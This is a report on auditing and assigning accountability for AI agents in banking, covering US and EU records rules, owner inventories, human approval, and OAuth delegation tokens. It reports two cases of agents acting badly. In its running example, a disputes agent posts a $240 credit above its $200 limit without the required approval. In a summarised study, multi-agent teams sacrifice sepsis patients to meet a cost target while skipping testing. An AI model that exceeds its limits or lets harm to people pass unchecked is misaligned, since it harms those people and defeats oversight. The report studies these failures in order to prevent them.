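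FINRA published its latest statement on agents in its 2027 oversight report, released on 7 December 2026. It warns that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that work with little human validation (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of its member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, double the share a year earlier, though the figure doesn't show how many run agents. FINRA suggests detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

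These are suggestions, not new rules. In January, InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* had already said that strong logging and audit capabilities were becoming a baseline expectation, without any formal rule change. The advice to keep agents out of trading systems is hard to reconcile with FINRA's earlier article, where Ruppert listed trade execution as one use of agents. A brokerage that followed the advice strictly could not run anything like the disputes agent. Detailed logs therefore matter most at firms that give their agents more access than FINRA suggests.

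### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It isn't enough to cite internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

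That wording is hard to satisfy when an agent makes the decision. Suppose a lending agent reads an application, orders a credit report, has a sub-agent check the applicant's income and then refuses the loan. If the bank later asks the language model why it refused, the model can write a fluent explanation about the applicant's debts even if an error in the income check caused the refusal. The bank therefore has to record each step as it happens, including what information the agent received and how it used it.

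For consumer credit, Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application, the notice and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The period for business credit is generally 12 months. The lender must also keep any other written or recorded information that it used in evaluating the application. In the example, this would include the credit report and the sub-agent's findings, so the regulation covers some of an agent's working material as well as its decision.

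### Regulation E and the $240 dispute

Regulation E requires the bank to act by certain dates and to keep evidence that it did. Suppose the customer reported the $240 charge on Monday 2 November 2026, the account is not new, and the bank closes for Veterans Day on 11 November. The bank then has until 17 November, the tenth business day, to finish its investigation or post a provisional credit. If it posts the credit, it may investigate for up to 90 days from the report, which takes it to 31 January 2027. (The limit is 45 days for most other transfers, but debit-card purchases in shops have the longer one.)

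The agent posted the credit on 10 November, a week early. The bank must be able to show:

- when the customer's report arrived, because the time limits for investigating run from that date;
- that it credited the disputed amount on time, with interest where the account earns it, and gave the customer full use of the money (it may withhold up to $50 in some cases);
- that it told the customer the amount and date of the credit within two business days, which here means by 13 November;
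- that it reported the result within three business days of finishing the investigation, and corrected any error within one business day of finding it.

The four log lines contain only part of this evidence. For example, the bank also needs the text of the email to prove that it told the customer the amount and date.

The deadline applies regardless of the bank's own rule about approving credits above $200. A credit can meet the deadline without approval, or miss it by waiting two weeks for approval.

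The records become more important if the bank decides in January that the customer did make the purchase and takes the $240 back. It must then explain its findings in writing and tell the customer they have the right to request the documents it relied on. The fraud check returned "fraud likely", which supports the customer. If nobody can tell whether the agent, or the employee who closed the case, relied on that result, the bank can't be sure which documents to hand over. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, the bank would also have the burden of proving in a lawsuit over the charge that the customer authorised it.

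The bank must keep evidence of compliance for at least two years from the date it had to act. For the provisional credit, that means until 17 November 2028, and somewhat longer for later steps, such as reporting the result. An email service that deletes sent messages after a year would destroy part of the evidence. Once the bank has notice of an investigation by its regulator or a lawsuit under the Act, it must keep the records until the matter ends.

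### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover a German bank that ran the same disputes agent, but normally not a US bank with customers only in the United States. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make solely automated decisions easier to justify under a contract.

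Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, can still apply when a decision is split between two companies. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a lender had refused a loan after a German credit agency gave the applicant a poor score. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as the decision if a bank's disputes agent refused refunds mainly because of it. The article might still apply if an employee had to approve every refusal but nearly always followed the agent. To show that a person really decided, the bank would want a record of what she saw and how often she disagreed.

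Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

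A bank could not meet this standard by sending the customer a log of thirty tool calls. But it would need something like that log to write an accurate explanation, and it normally has one month to reply.

The Court ruled directly on logs in the Pankki S case of June 2023, in which a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. It held that customers are entitled to the dates and purposes of such look-ups, but not to the employees' names unless the customers need those names to exercise their rights effectively. Even then, the bank must take the employees' own rights into account. An agent has no privacy to protect, so this reason for withholding a name would not cover an agent's identifier. The log line for case D-20417 would cause a European bank a different problem, because it gives a date but no purpose and names an analyst who had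 already gone home.

The GDPR has no minimum period for keeping these records, but an organisation may not keep personal data for longer than it needs them. The bank has to choose a period long enough to answer a challenge and be able to justify it.

### The duties side by side

| Rule | Trigger | What to keep | Minimum period | Who must be able to read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Use or supply of a high-risk AI system, from December 2027 for Annex III | Logs that the system generates automatically | Six months; financial institutions keep them with their financial-services records | Competent authorities, on request |
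| SEC Rule 17a-4 | A brokerage firm keeps required records electronically | The records, in WORM storage or with a full history of changes | Six years for ledgers; three for order records and communications | Staff of the SEC, FINRA and state securities regulators |
| Regulation B | An application for credit | Application, information used to evaluate it, notice and reasons | 25 months for consumers; generally 12 for businesses | The applicant (reasons only); the lender's regulator |
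| Regulation E | A customer reports an error in an electronic transfer | Evidence of compliance | Two years | The customer (findings and, after a rejected claim, documents relied on); the bank's regulator |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An automated decision with significant effects on a person | Enough to explain the decision and show any human involvement | None | The person affected, in plain language; the data protection authority or a court |

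The GDPR limits how long a bank can keep logs that contain personal data, so the bank can't apply the longest retention period to every log. The AI Act's six-month period may be too short for an agent that handles US payments or loans.

### Which rules require a name or a chain of authority

None of the rules in the five rows requires a record of which agent acted, which version it was, or how authority passed from a person to the agent and then to a sub-agent. Regulation E is mostly about the outcome and its timing. Regulation B and the GDPR also require the reasons, which an organisation can rarely give accurately without knowing what information its agent used. The brokerage rules require the identities of people, not agents. Article 12 of the AI Act requires names only for remote biometric identification, and only those of the people who verified a match.

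*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) reads Article 12 more broadly. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for conformity where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Its account of these failures is convincing, but its reading of the law is more doubtful, because Article 12 requires the recording of events "relevant for" identifying risks and monitoring the system and never mentions delegation. A regulator could decide that a hand-off between agents is a relevant event, but the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

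European securities law requires more. Under Article 26 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, an investment firm's transaction reports must identify the client, as well as the people and computer algorithms within the firm responsible for the investment decision and its execution. That covers the principal and the software, but a report with one place for the decision and one for the execution would not capture a longer chain of sub-agents. No comparable requirement applies to the $240 credit. If the bank kept the case file and the text of the email, it could prove that it had credited the customer on time, even if it never found out which program had posted the money.

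## Naming who answers for the agent

Nobody can sue, fine or dismiss an agent. Good records might let an investigator trace the $240 credit to the agent that posted it, but they identify the person responsible only if the bank has named one. The bank should do that before the agent starts work, because after a costly mistake everyone involved has a reason to say that the agent belonged to somebody else.

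### The inventory entry

Regulators mention owners and inventories but leave most of the details to the bank. A workable procedure has six steps, in this order:

1. Enter the agent in an inventory under its own identifier, with a separate entry for each use of the same software.
2. Record its purpose, the actions it may take, the systems it may use and the version in service.
3. Name one accountable owner who has the power to stop it, and a deputy with the same power.
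4. Name the owner of every system that the agent touches.
5. Decide who approves changes to the agent.
6. Decide what happens when the owner leaves or moves to another job.

On 10 November 2026 the entry for the disputes agent might have looked like this (the people are fictional):

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | AG-0117, disputes agent |
| Purpose | Give customers provisional credit on disputed debit-card charges and tell them about it |
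| Version | 4.1, in service since 2 November 2026; covers the language model, instructions, tools and limits |
| May do alone | Read dispute cases; request a fraud check; post provisional credits up to $200; email the customer about a credit |
| Needs a person's approval | Any provisional credit above $200 |
| May not do | Reject a dispute, take back a credit or change a customer's details |
| Who may start it | Analysts in the card disputes team |
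| Agents it may call | The fraud checker, AG-0092, and no other |
| Accountable owner | Maria Okafor, head of card disputes; deputy Tom Lindqvist |
| System owners | Customer records: head of customer data. Fraud checker: head of fraud analytics. Ledger: financial controller. Email: head of customer communications |
| Changes | Okafor approves every change; the financial controller also approves changes to the credit limit |
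| How to stop it | Okafor, Lindqvist or the overnight operations desk can switch it off; the disputes team then works the queue by hand |
| If the owner leaves | Lindqvist takes over the same day; the agent stops if the bank names no new owner within ten business days |

Under this entry the $240 credit needed a person's approval, and Okafor answers for it, although the customer-records log names the analyst.

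The agent's owner must be able to stop it quickly, even outside office hours. The agent handles about four disputes a minute, so if Okafor needs five minutes to find a colleague with the right password, it will handle about 20 more. Stopping the agent also leaves a queue of customers, and the bank still has to finish investigating the $240 charge or credit the customer by 17 November. An owner with nobody to take over the queue will hesitate to stop the agent.

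A sensible choice of owner is the most junior person who can both stop the agent and order changes to it. A committee can set policy for agents, but it can't take an urgent call in the evening. A chief operating officer responsible for 300 agents won't know much about any of them, and the analyst who starts the agent each afternoon can't change it. A single owner may be too relaxed about errors, as when a head of disputes wants the queue cleared quickly, so it makes sense to require a second signature on changes that affect money.

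A vendor's switch to a different language model counts as a change too. Whoever wrote a change shouldn't be the one to approve it.

An agent will keep running after its owner leaves, because nothing in the software depends on that person. The bank can link the inventory to its personnel records, so that a resignation brings up every agent in the leaver's name. Okafor would then hand over open complaints, unfinished changes and known faults along with the title. The agent uses the analyst's login, so closing her account if she left would stop it without warning. The IT department might therefore be tempted to leave the account open. The bank can avoid this by giving the agent its own credentials, which can be withdrawn separately.

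### When several teams have a claim

The disputes agent was easy to assign because one department uses it for one job. Many agents are harder.

The department that uses an agent is usually a better owner than the department that built it, as long as the users can stop the agent without asking the builders. The builders remain responsible for fixing defects. Suppose the technology department built an agent that the disputes department uses. The technology department knows how the agent works and can repair it, which is a reason to make it the owner. But the disputes department chose to use the agent, hears the complaints and knows what a correct credit looks like. If twenty departments use the same agent unaltered, however, each may assume that another has tested it. The builders should then own the common version, and each department should own its own use of it.

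The owner of a vendor's agent should be a bank employee, even though the vendor controls the code and may update it overnight. The bank owes the customer the credit, whatever its contract says about the software, and the bank decides whether the agent can reach the ledger at all. To make the owner's job manageable, the contract should require notice before the vendor changes the model, access to the vendor's logs, and help with investigations. If the vendor refuses to give notice, the owner can reduce what the agent may do, for example by letting it draft credits but not post them.

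Shared sub-agents raise another difficulty. The fraud checker might serve disputes, card issuing and lending, and the bank has three options:

- The three departments own it jointly. This seems fair, but if disputes wants it off at 18:36 and lending wants it on, nobody can decide.
- Each department runs its own copy. Responsibility is then clear, but the bank has three versions to test, and they will drift apart.
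- One department owns it and the others are registered users. The fraud department then answers for the quality of the score, and Okafor answers for how the disputes agent uses it.

The last option is generally best. Separate copies make sense when the departments need different things from the checker, such as a higher threshold for lending.

The disputes department decides on the credit, and finance runs the ledger. Suppose the agent credits the wrong account because the ledger's list of accounts is out of date. The bank could assign responsibility to the department that started the action, which gives the customer one place to complain and one person a view of the whole task. Or it could assign responsibility to the owner of the system where the money moved, who understands that system and can block a payment. A reasonable division is for Okafor to answer to the customer and for the financial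 controller to answer inside the bank for the faulty list. The controller would also answer for a ledger that accepted a $240 credit with no approval attached. Either should be able to stop the agent, but both should have to agree before it starts again.

### When a human approval is real

Approving an action in advance can prevent a mistake but causes delays. Supervising the agent while it works is quicker and suits actions the bank can reverse. For the disputes agent, a bank might combine the two, with a person approving each credit above $200 and a supervisor watching the rest. An automatic limit, such as a pause once the evening's credits reach $5,000, would help the supervisor, who otherwise has about 15 seconds per dispute.

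The agent could have held the $240 credit until the morning at little cost, since the deadline was a week away.

Suppose the bank holds all 40 cases overnight, and a team leader approves them all between 9:00 and 9:20 the next morning. She has 30 seconds per case to read the customer's account of the charge, compare it with the card transaction, look at the fraud result and check that the credit is going to the right account. If a careful review takes four minutes, reviewing all 40 cases would take two hours and 40 minutes. If only ten of the credits are above $200, carefully reviewing just those would take 40 minutes and protect customers better than rushing through all 40.

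An approval is real only if the approver sees the proposed action and the evidence for it while she can still refuse. She also needs enough knowledge to judge the action, and her refusal has to stop it without getting her into trouble for slowing the queue. Each approval should cover one exact action. If the agent later changes the amount from $240 to $420, it needs a new approval.

Speed alone doesn't prove that an approver failed to check a proposal, because some cases are simple. Refusals are better evidence. If 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the errors are independent, a batch of 40 has about a 13% chance of containing none, so one morning without a refusal means little. The chance that five such batches contain no errors is below 1 in 28,000, so an approver who has refused nothing in all five is almost certainly missing errors. To use this test, the bank needs a separate estimate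 of the agent's error rate, for instance from a second employee who rechecks a sample. It could also slip a few deliberately wrong proposals into the queue and count how many the approver catches.

### The moral crumple zone

If one of the 40 credits turns out to be wrong, the team leader's name is on it. The leader may then be in the position that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology at their own expense.

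One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, cooling water drained away, and operators who misread the situation shut off the backup pumps. Headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

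In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the vehicle's built-in automatic braking. The press soon focused on the safety driver, who may have been looking at her phone. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elish also draws on research showing that pilots tend to become less aware as automation increases and are bad at taking over in a sudden emergency. Someone who supervises an agent for weeks without incident is in much the same position.

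The argument has limits, some of which Elish acknowledges. The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse. The article covers public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a handful of famous accidents can't show how often blame goes to the wrong person. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians largely escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had established that the manufacturer was at fault. Operators are probably less likely to be wrongly blamed when someone has established the facts before the public hears of the accident, which is a reason to keep a good audit trail.

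In the running example, the analyst is the most likely crumple zone. She could be blamed because her login is on the first log line, even though she had no way to change or watch the agent, which started work after she had gone home.

The usual reply to Elish's problem is that authority must match accountability. Okafor couldn't have predicted each of the agent's steps, but she accepted its limits, could veto changes to it and could switch it off. It is fair to hold her to account for those decisions. If she had asked for a lower limit and the bank's management had refused, management should have answered for the refusal. Similarly, the team leader answers for her judgement of what was on the screen, and whoever gave her 20 minutes for 40 cases answers for the pace.

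A bank can still satisfy this principle on paper by naming an owner who has all the formal powers but no time to use them. The inventory entry would then make the owner a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent. One practical check is whether the owner has ever stopped the agent or rejected a change, and how the bank reacted.

### How the law assigns responsibility

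*Agentic AI Part II*, a blog post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes responsibility for an agent's actions as unsettled in the United States. The firm doubts that courts will treat agents as legal persons, since an agent can't pay damages or appear in court. Court decisions so far are consistent with that view.

The best-known case about who answers for an automated agent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada decided in 2024. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying the ticket, but the airline's policy excluded claims made after the journey. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate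 legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but the case also shows why evidence matters. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked or give its own figure for the reduced fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A bank that can't produce its agent's email may likewise have to rely on the customer's copy.

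California has since written a similar principle into statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), described the bill, AB 316, as a guardrail that would hold up as the technology evolves.

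The statute is narrow because defendants keep their other arguments. If the disputes agent sent a Californian's credit to a stranger, the bank could still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the vendor was more at fault. To make the last argument, the bank would need to show which version was running and who had set it up, so the statute gives both companies a reason to keep records.

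An American appeals court also considered who answers for an agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and won a preliminary injunction, which the appeals court overturned. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, that "whoever" means a person, and that the agent is only a tool, so the user was the one who had accessed Amazon. In September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

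The ruling depended on how the product worked. The agent sent screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions, and only the browser communicated with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker's servers contacted the website directly, might change the result. The court was also judging Amazon's chances early in the case, and it left contract and tort claims open. The disputes agent runs on a schedule after the analyst has left, so a court might not treat everything it does as her act.

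These authorities all hold a person or a company responsible, not the software, but they don't help a bank decide which of its employees should answer for an agent. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in that manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager personally, provided they show that he or she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Banks must also take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information needed for the job.

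In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority used its powers over individuals to fine Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. TSB's move to a new IT system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca hadn't made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A senior manager whose department runs a vendor's agent could face the same criticism. The reasonable-steps test offers some protection against becoming a crumple zone, because it takes account of what the manager was in a position to do. Okafor would probably be too junior to count as a senior manager under the regime, so a British bank would want its inventory to show which senior manager she reports to.

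### How responsibility gets lost

In 2012, warnings reached a group of people at the brokerage firm Knight Capital and nobody acted, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. In late July, a technician installed new code for the firm's order router but missed one of its eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The missed server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that could no longer detect when it had filled an order.

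On 1 August, between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails about the fault to a group of Knight's staff. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the opening, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

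Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account, but the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one was coming from. (The bank's shared ledger account has the same weakness.) Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those fail as well. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

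The router followed fixed rules, so the Knight case is better evidence about organisations than about agents. The SEC's findings concern missing controls, and its order doesn't discuss who owned the router. Having an owner would not have been enough to find the missed server. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the losses, as could including the emails in the firm's monitoring. Both measures require someone whose job is to do the checking or reading. An owner with clear authority to disconnect the router might also have stopped it in less than 45 minutes.

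Agents working together can also lose track of who is responsible. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. The study tested five models from the AI company Anthropic, running each arrangement about 30 times per model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. That would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

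Teams sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams' sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed the harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the average gap between teams and single agents fell from 24 points to 4.

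They also tried several remedies:

| Arrangement | Average gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Written safety specification from the manager agent | 15 |
| One agent as safety lead, free to change any part of the software | 26 |
| Safety lead and written specification together | 32 |

Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's work or pass concerns up to the manager. This failure of shared responsibility resembles the case of Knight's 97 emails, and it suggests that owners of multi-agent systems should give one agent the job of checking the final result.

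The evidence for this mechanism is weaker outside the sepsis task. When the agents built a news recommender and had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The missing checks consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that annotated the sepsis transcripts was also shown how each run had ended, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All five models came from one company. The safety lead was itself an agent, so a bank that adopted the arrangement would still need Okafor's name in the inventory.

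## Giving the agent an identity that every system can recognise

The bank's inventory lists the disputes agent as AG-0117, but that identifier appears in none of the four log lines for the $240 credit. The agent presented a different credential to each system, and each system logged the name on the credential it received. To get AG-0117 into the logs, the bank has to change how the agent logs in.

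### Four ways for an agent to log in

An agent can use a shared service account, the login of the person it works for (impersonation) or an identity of its own. It can also use delegation, in which its credential contains both its own name and the person's. The same ledger entry would look different under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Name on the ledger line | What the line leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
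| Shared service account | integration-shared | Which program posted the credit, and for whom |
| Impersonation | p.nowak | Whether the analyst or some software posted it |
| Agent's own identity | AG-0117 | For whom the agent acted |
| Delegation | AG-0117 for p.nowak | Whether anyone approved this particular credit |

A shared account is defensible where nobody will need to know which program made a call, for example when several programs look up branch opening hours. It is a poor choice for anything that moves money. If only one program uses a service account, the account works much like the program's own identity.

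Impersonation hides the agent by design. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues from January 2020, describes an impersonator as indistinguishable from the party it impersonates, within the rights that the credential covers. A bank can reduce the harm an agent can do by restricting those rights or issuing a single-use credential, but neither makes the log clearer.

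Impersonation is defensible when the person sees each action before it takes effect and could have done it herself. If an assistant fills in a form and the analyst presses the button, her name on the log line is accurate. Nowak, the analyst in the example, had no chance to check the $240 credit. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, says that handing work credentials to agents has become a common shortcut. It gives no figures but warns that the practice creates accountability gaps, which matter particularly in financial transactions.

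The agent's own identity suits work that no particular person requested. If the bank ran the disputes list automatically every evening, the bank would be the principal. Adding an analyst's name would only expose her to blame for something she hadn't started.

Delegation suits work that a person requested, as Nowak did when she started the agent on her list. It also lets the ledger check both the person's permissions and the agent's. The ledger can refuse the credit if Nowak has no authority over disputes, or if AG-0117 isn't allowed to post credits. Without both checks, a junior employee could use an agent with wide access to do things that the bank doesn't let her do herself. South notes that some agents alternate between working for a user and working alone, so a bank should choose the arrangement for each task rather than for each agent.

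### How delegation works

OAuth is a family of standards that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. The person signs in to an authorization server, which gives the program an access token. This is a short-lived digital credential that tells a system who is calling and what the caller may do. The server normally signs the token, so the receiving system can detect a forgery. Inside is a list of labelled facts, or claims:

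- "iss" is the issuer, the server that made the token.
- "sub" is the subject, the person or program that the token is about.
- "aud" is the audience, the system that may accept the token.
- "scope" is the list of permitted actions.
- "exp" is the time when the token expires.

Delegation needs two tokens, which the agent exchanges for a new one. First, Nowak signs in at 17:20 and starts the agent, and the authorization server issues a token about her. (Real tokens give the time in seconds since 1970. The examples use local time, and their names and permissions are invented.)

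```json
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
  "aud": "bank-login",
  "sub": "p.nowak",
  "scope": "cases:read fraud:request transactions:read credits:post email:send",
  "exp": "20:00:00",
  "may_act": { "sub": "AG-0117" }
}
```

The "may_act" claim means that AG-0117 may act for Nowak. Second, the agent obtains a token that establishes its own identity:

```json
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
  "aud": "bank-login",
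  "sub": "AG-0117",
  "exp": "18:45:00"
}
```

Third, when the agent is ready to post the credit, it sends both tokens to the authorization server. It labels Nowak's as the subject token and its own as the actor token, and asks for permission to post credits in the ledger. Fourth, the server checks that both tokens are valid, compares the "may_act" claim with the agent's identity, applies the bank's own rules and issues a new token:

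```json
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
  "aud": "ledger",
  "sub": "p.nowak",
  "scope": "credits:post",
  "exp": "18:37:15",
  "act": { "sub": "AG-0117" }
}
```

The token's subject is still Nowak, and its "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent. The ledger now has both names, but its developers must make it log them, because the token expires within a minute and may leave no other record.

A bank can adopt token exchange and still end up with impersonation. The actor token is optional, and if the agent sends only Nowak's token, the new token will contain only her name. Even when the agent sends both tokens, Jones and colleagues leave it to the authorization server whether to put both names in the new token. The bank therefore has to set its server to refuse exchanges without an actor token.

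### Passing authority to a sub-agent

The disputes agent asks the fraud checker, AG-0092, to score the card. It first exchanges its tokens for one whose audience is the fraud checker. The fraud checker needs the customer's recent transactions, so it makes an exchange of its own. It sends the token it has just received as the subject token, with its own identity as the actor token, and gets this:

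```json
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
  "aud": "card-history",
  "sub": "p.nowak",
  "scope": "transactions:read",
  "exp": "18:37:09",
  "act": {
    "sub": "AG-0092",
    "act": { "sub": "AG-0117" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, and each claim nested inside it identifies an earlier one. Read from the inside out, the token shows that AG-0117 acted for Nowak and then handed part of the work to AG-0092. The fraud line in the original log was missing this link.

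Permissions should narrow at each step:

| Token | Where it works | Permissions | Valid for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowak's | Authorization server | All five | Until 20:00 |
| Disputes agent's, for the fraud checker | Fraud checker | Request a fraud check; read transactions | One minute |
| Fraud checker's, for the card history | Card-history system | Read transactions | Under one minute |
| Disputes agent's, for the ledger | Ledger | Post credits | One minute |

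If an attacker took over the fraud checker, the tokens it holds would not work in the ledger. But the standard doesn't require permissions to narrow, so the bank has to set its authorization server to refuse any permission that the incoming token lacks. Agents should also request a separate token for each system, because a request that lists several systems and several permissions covers every permission at every system. An agent that asks to read customer records and write to the ledger in a single request is also asking to write to customer records.

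Scopes are also coarse. The "credits:post" scope covers a credit of any size, so the ledger or the authorization server must enforce the $200 limit separately. NIST's post points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for finer permissions. With it, an agent could ask to post exactly $240 to the account ending 8830, and the server could withhold the token until somebody approved the request.

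Jones and colleagues require a system deciding whether to allow a request to consider only the token's main claims and the current actor, because earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". The fraud checker can refuse any caller except AG-0117, since AG-0117 is the current actor in the token it receives, but the card-history system can't refuse a request because AG-0117 appears earlier in the chain. This restriction matters less for an audit trail, because an investigator wants to read the history, not use it to allow or refuse requests.

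The chain's reliability is a bigger concern. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain across successive exchanges. One server might keep every earlier actor while another drops them all. Their draft, which has a co-author at JPMorgan Chase, proposes six ways of handling the chain, some with cryptographic proof. Until something like it becomes a standard, a bank should have its authorization server log every exchange, so an investigator can compare a token's chain with the server's record.

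### Proving identity without a stored password

All of this depends on the token that identifies the agent. If the agent gets that token using a password stored in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can log in as AG-0117. According to NIST's post, keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Workload identity removes the stored password. (A workload is a running piece of software.) The platform that runs the program checks what it is and vouches for it. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open specification for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. The process is roughly this:

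1. An administrator registers a description of the program, such as a fingerprint of its software package, and the name it should receive.
2. SPIRE checks the identity of each machine on which the program may run.
3. When the agent starts, it asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity, without presenting a password.
4. The component finds out from the operating system which program is asking, and compares the answer with the registered description.
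5. If the two match, SPIRE issues a short-lived, signed identity document and replaces it before it expires.

The agent uses this document to obtain the actor token for the exchange.

SPIRE can establish which software is running but not whether it is behaving properly. It also can't tell apart two agents that run from the same package under the same operating-system account. Agents on employees' own computers are harder to identify, because they often run under the employee's account with all of its access. A bank can put such an agent in a container, a closed-off environment with its own identity and limited access.

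Access tokens can still be stolen. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and in 2025 attackers used stolen ones to read many companies' customer records. If a thief used AG-0117's token to post a credit, the ledger would record AG-0117 as having posted it. The remedy is to tie the token to a private key, so that the caller must also prove it holds the key. South points out that FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers, already requires tokens of this kind.

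### Telling agents, versions and running copies apart

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, ask whether the details in an agent's identity should be fixed or should last only for one task. An investigator needs some of each:

| Level | Example | When it changes | What it leads to |
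| --- | --- | --- | --- |
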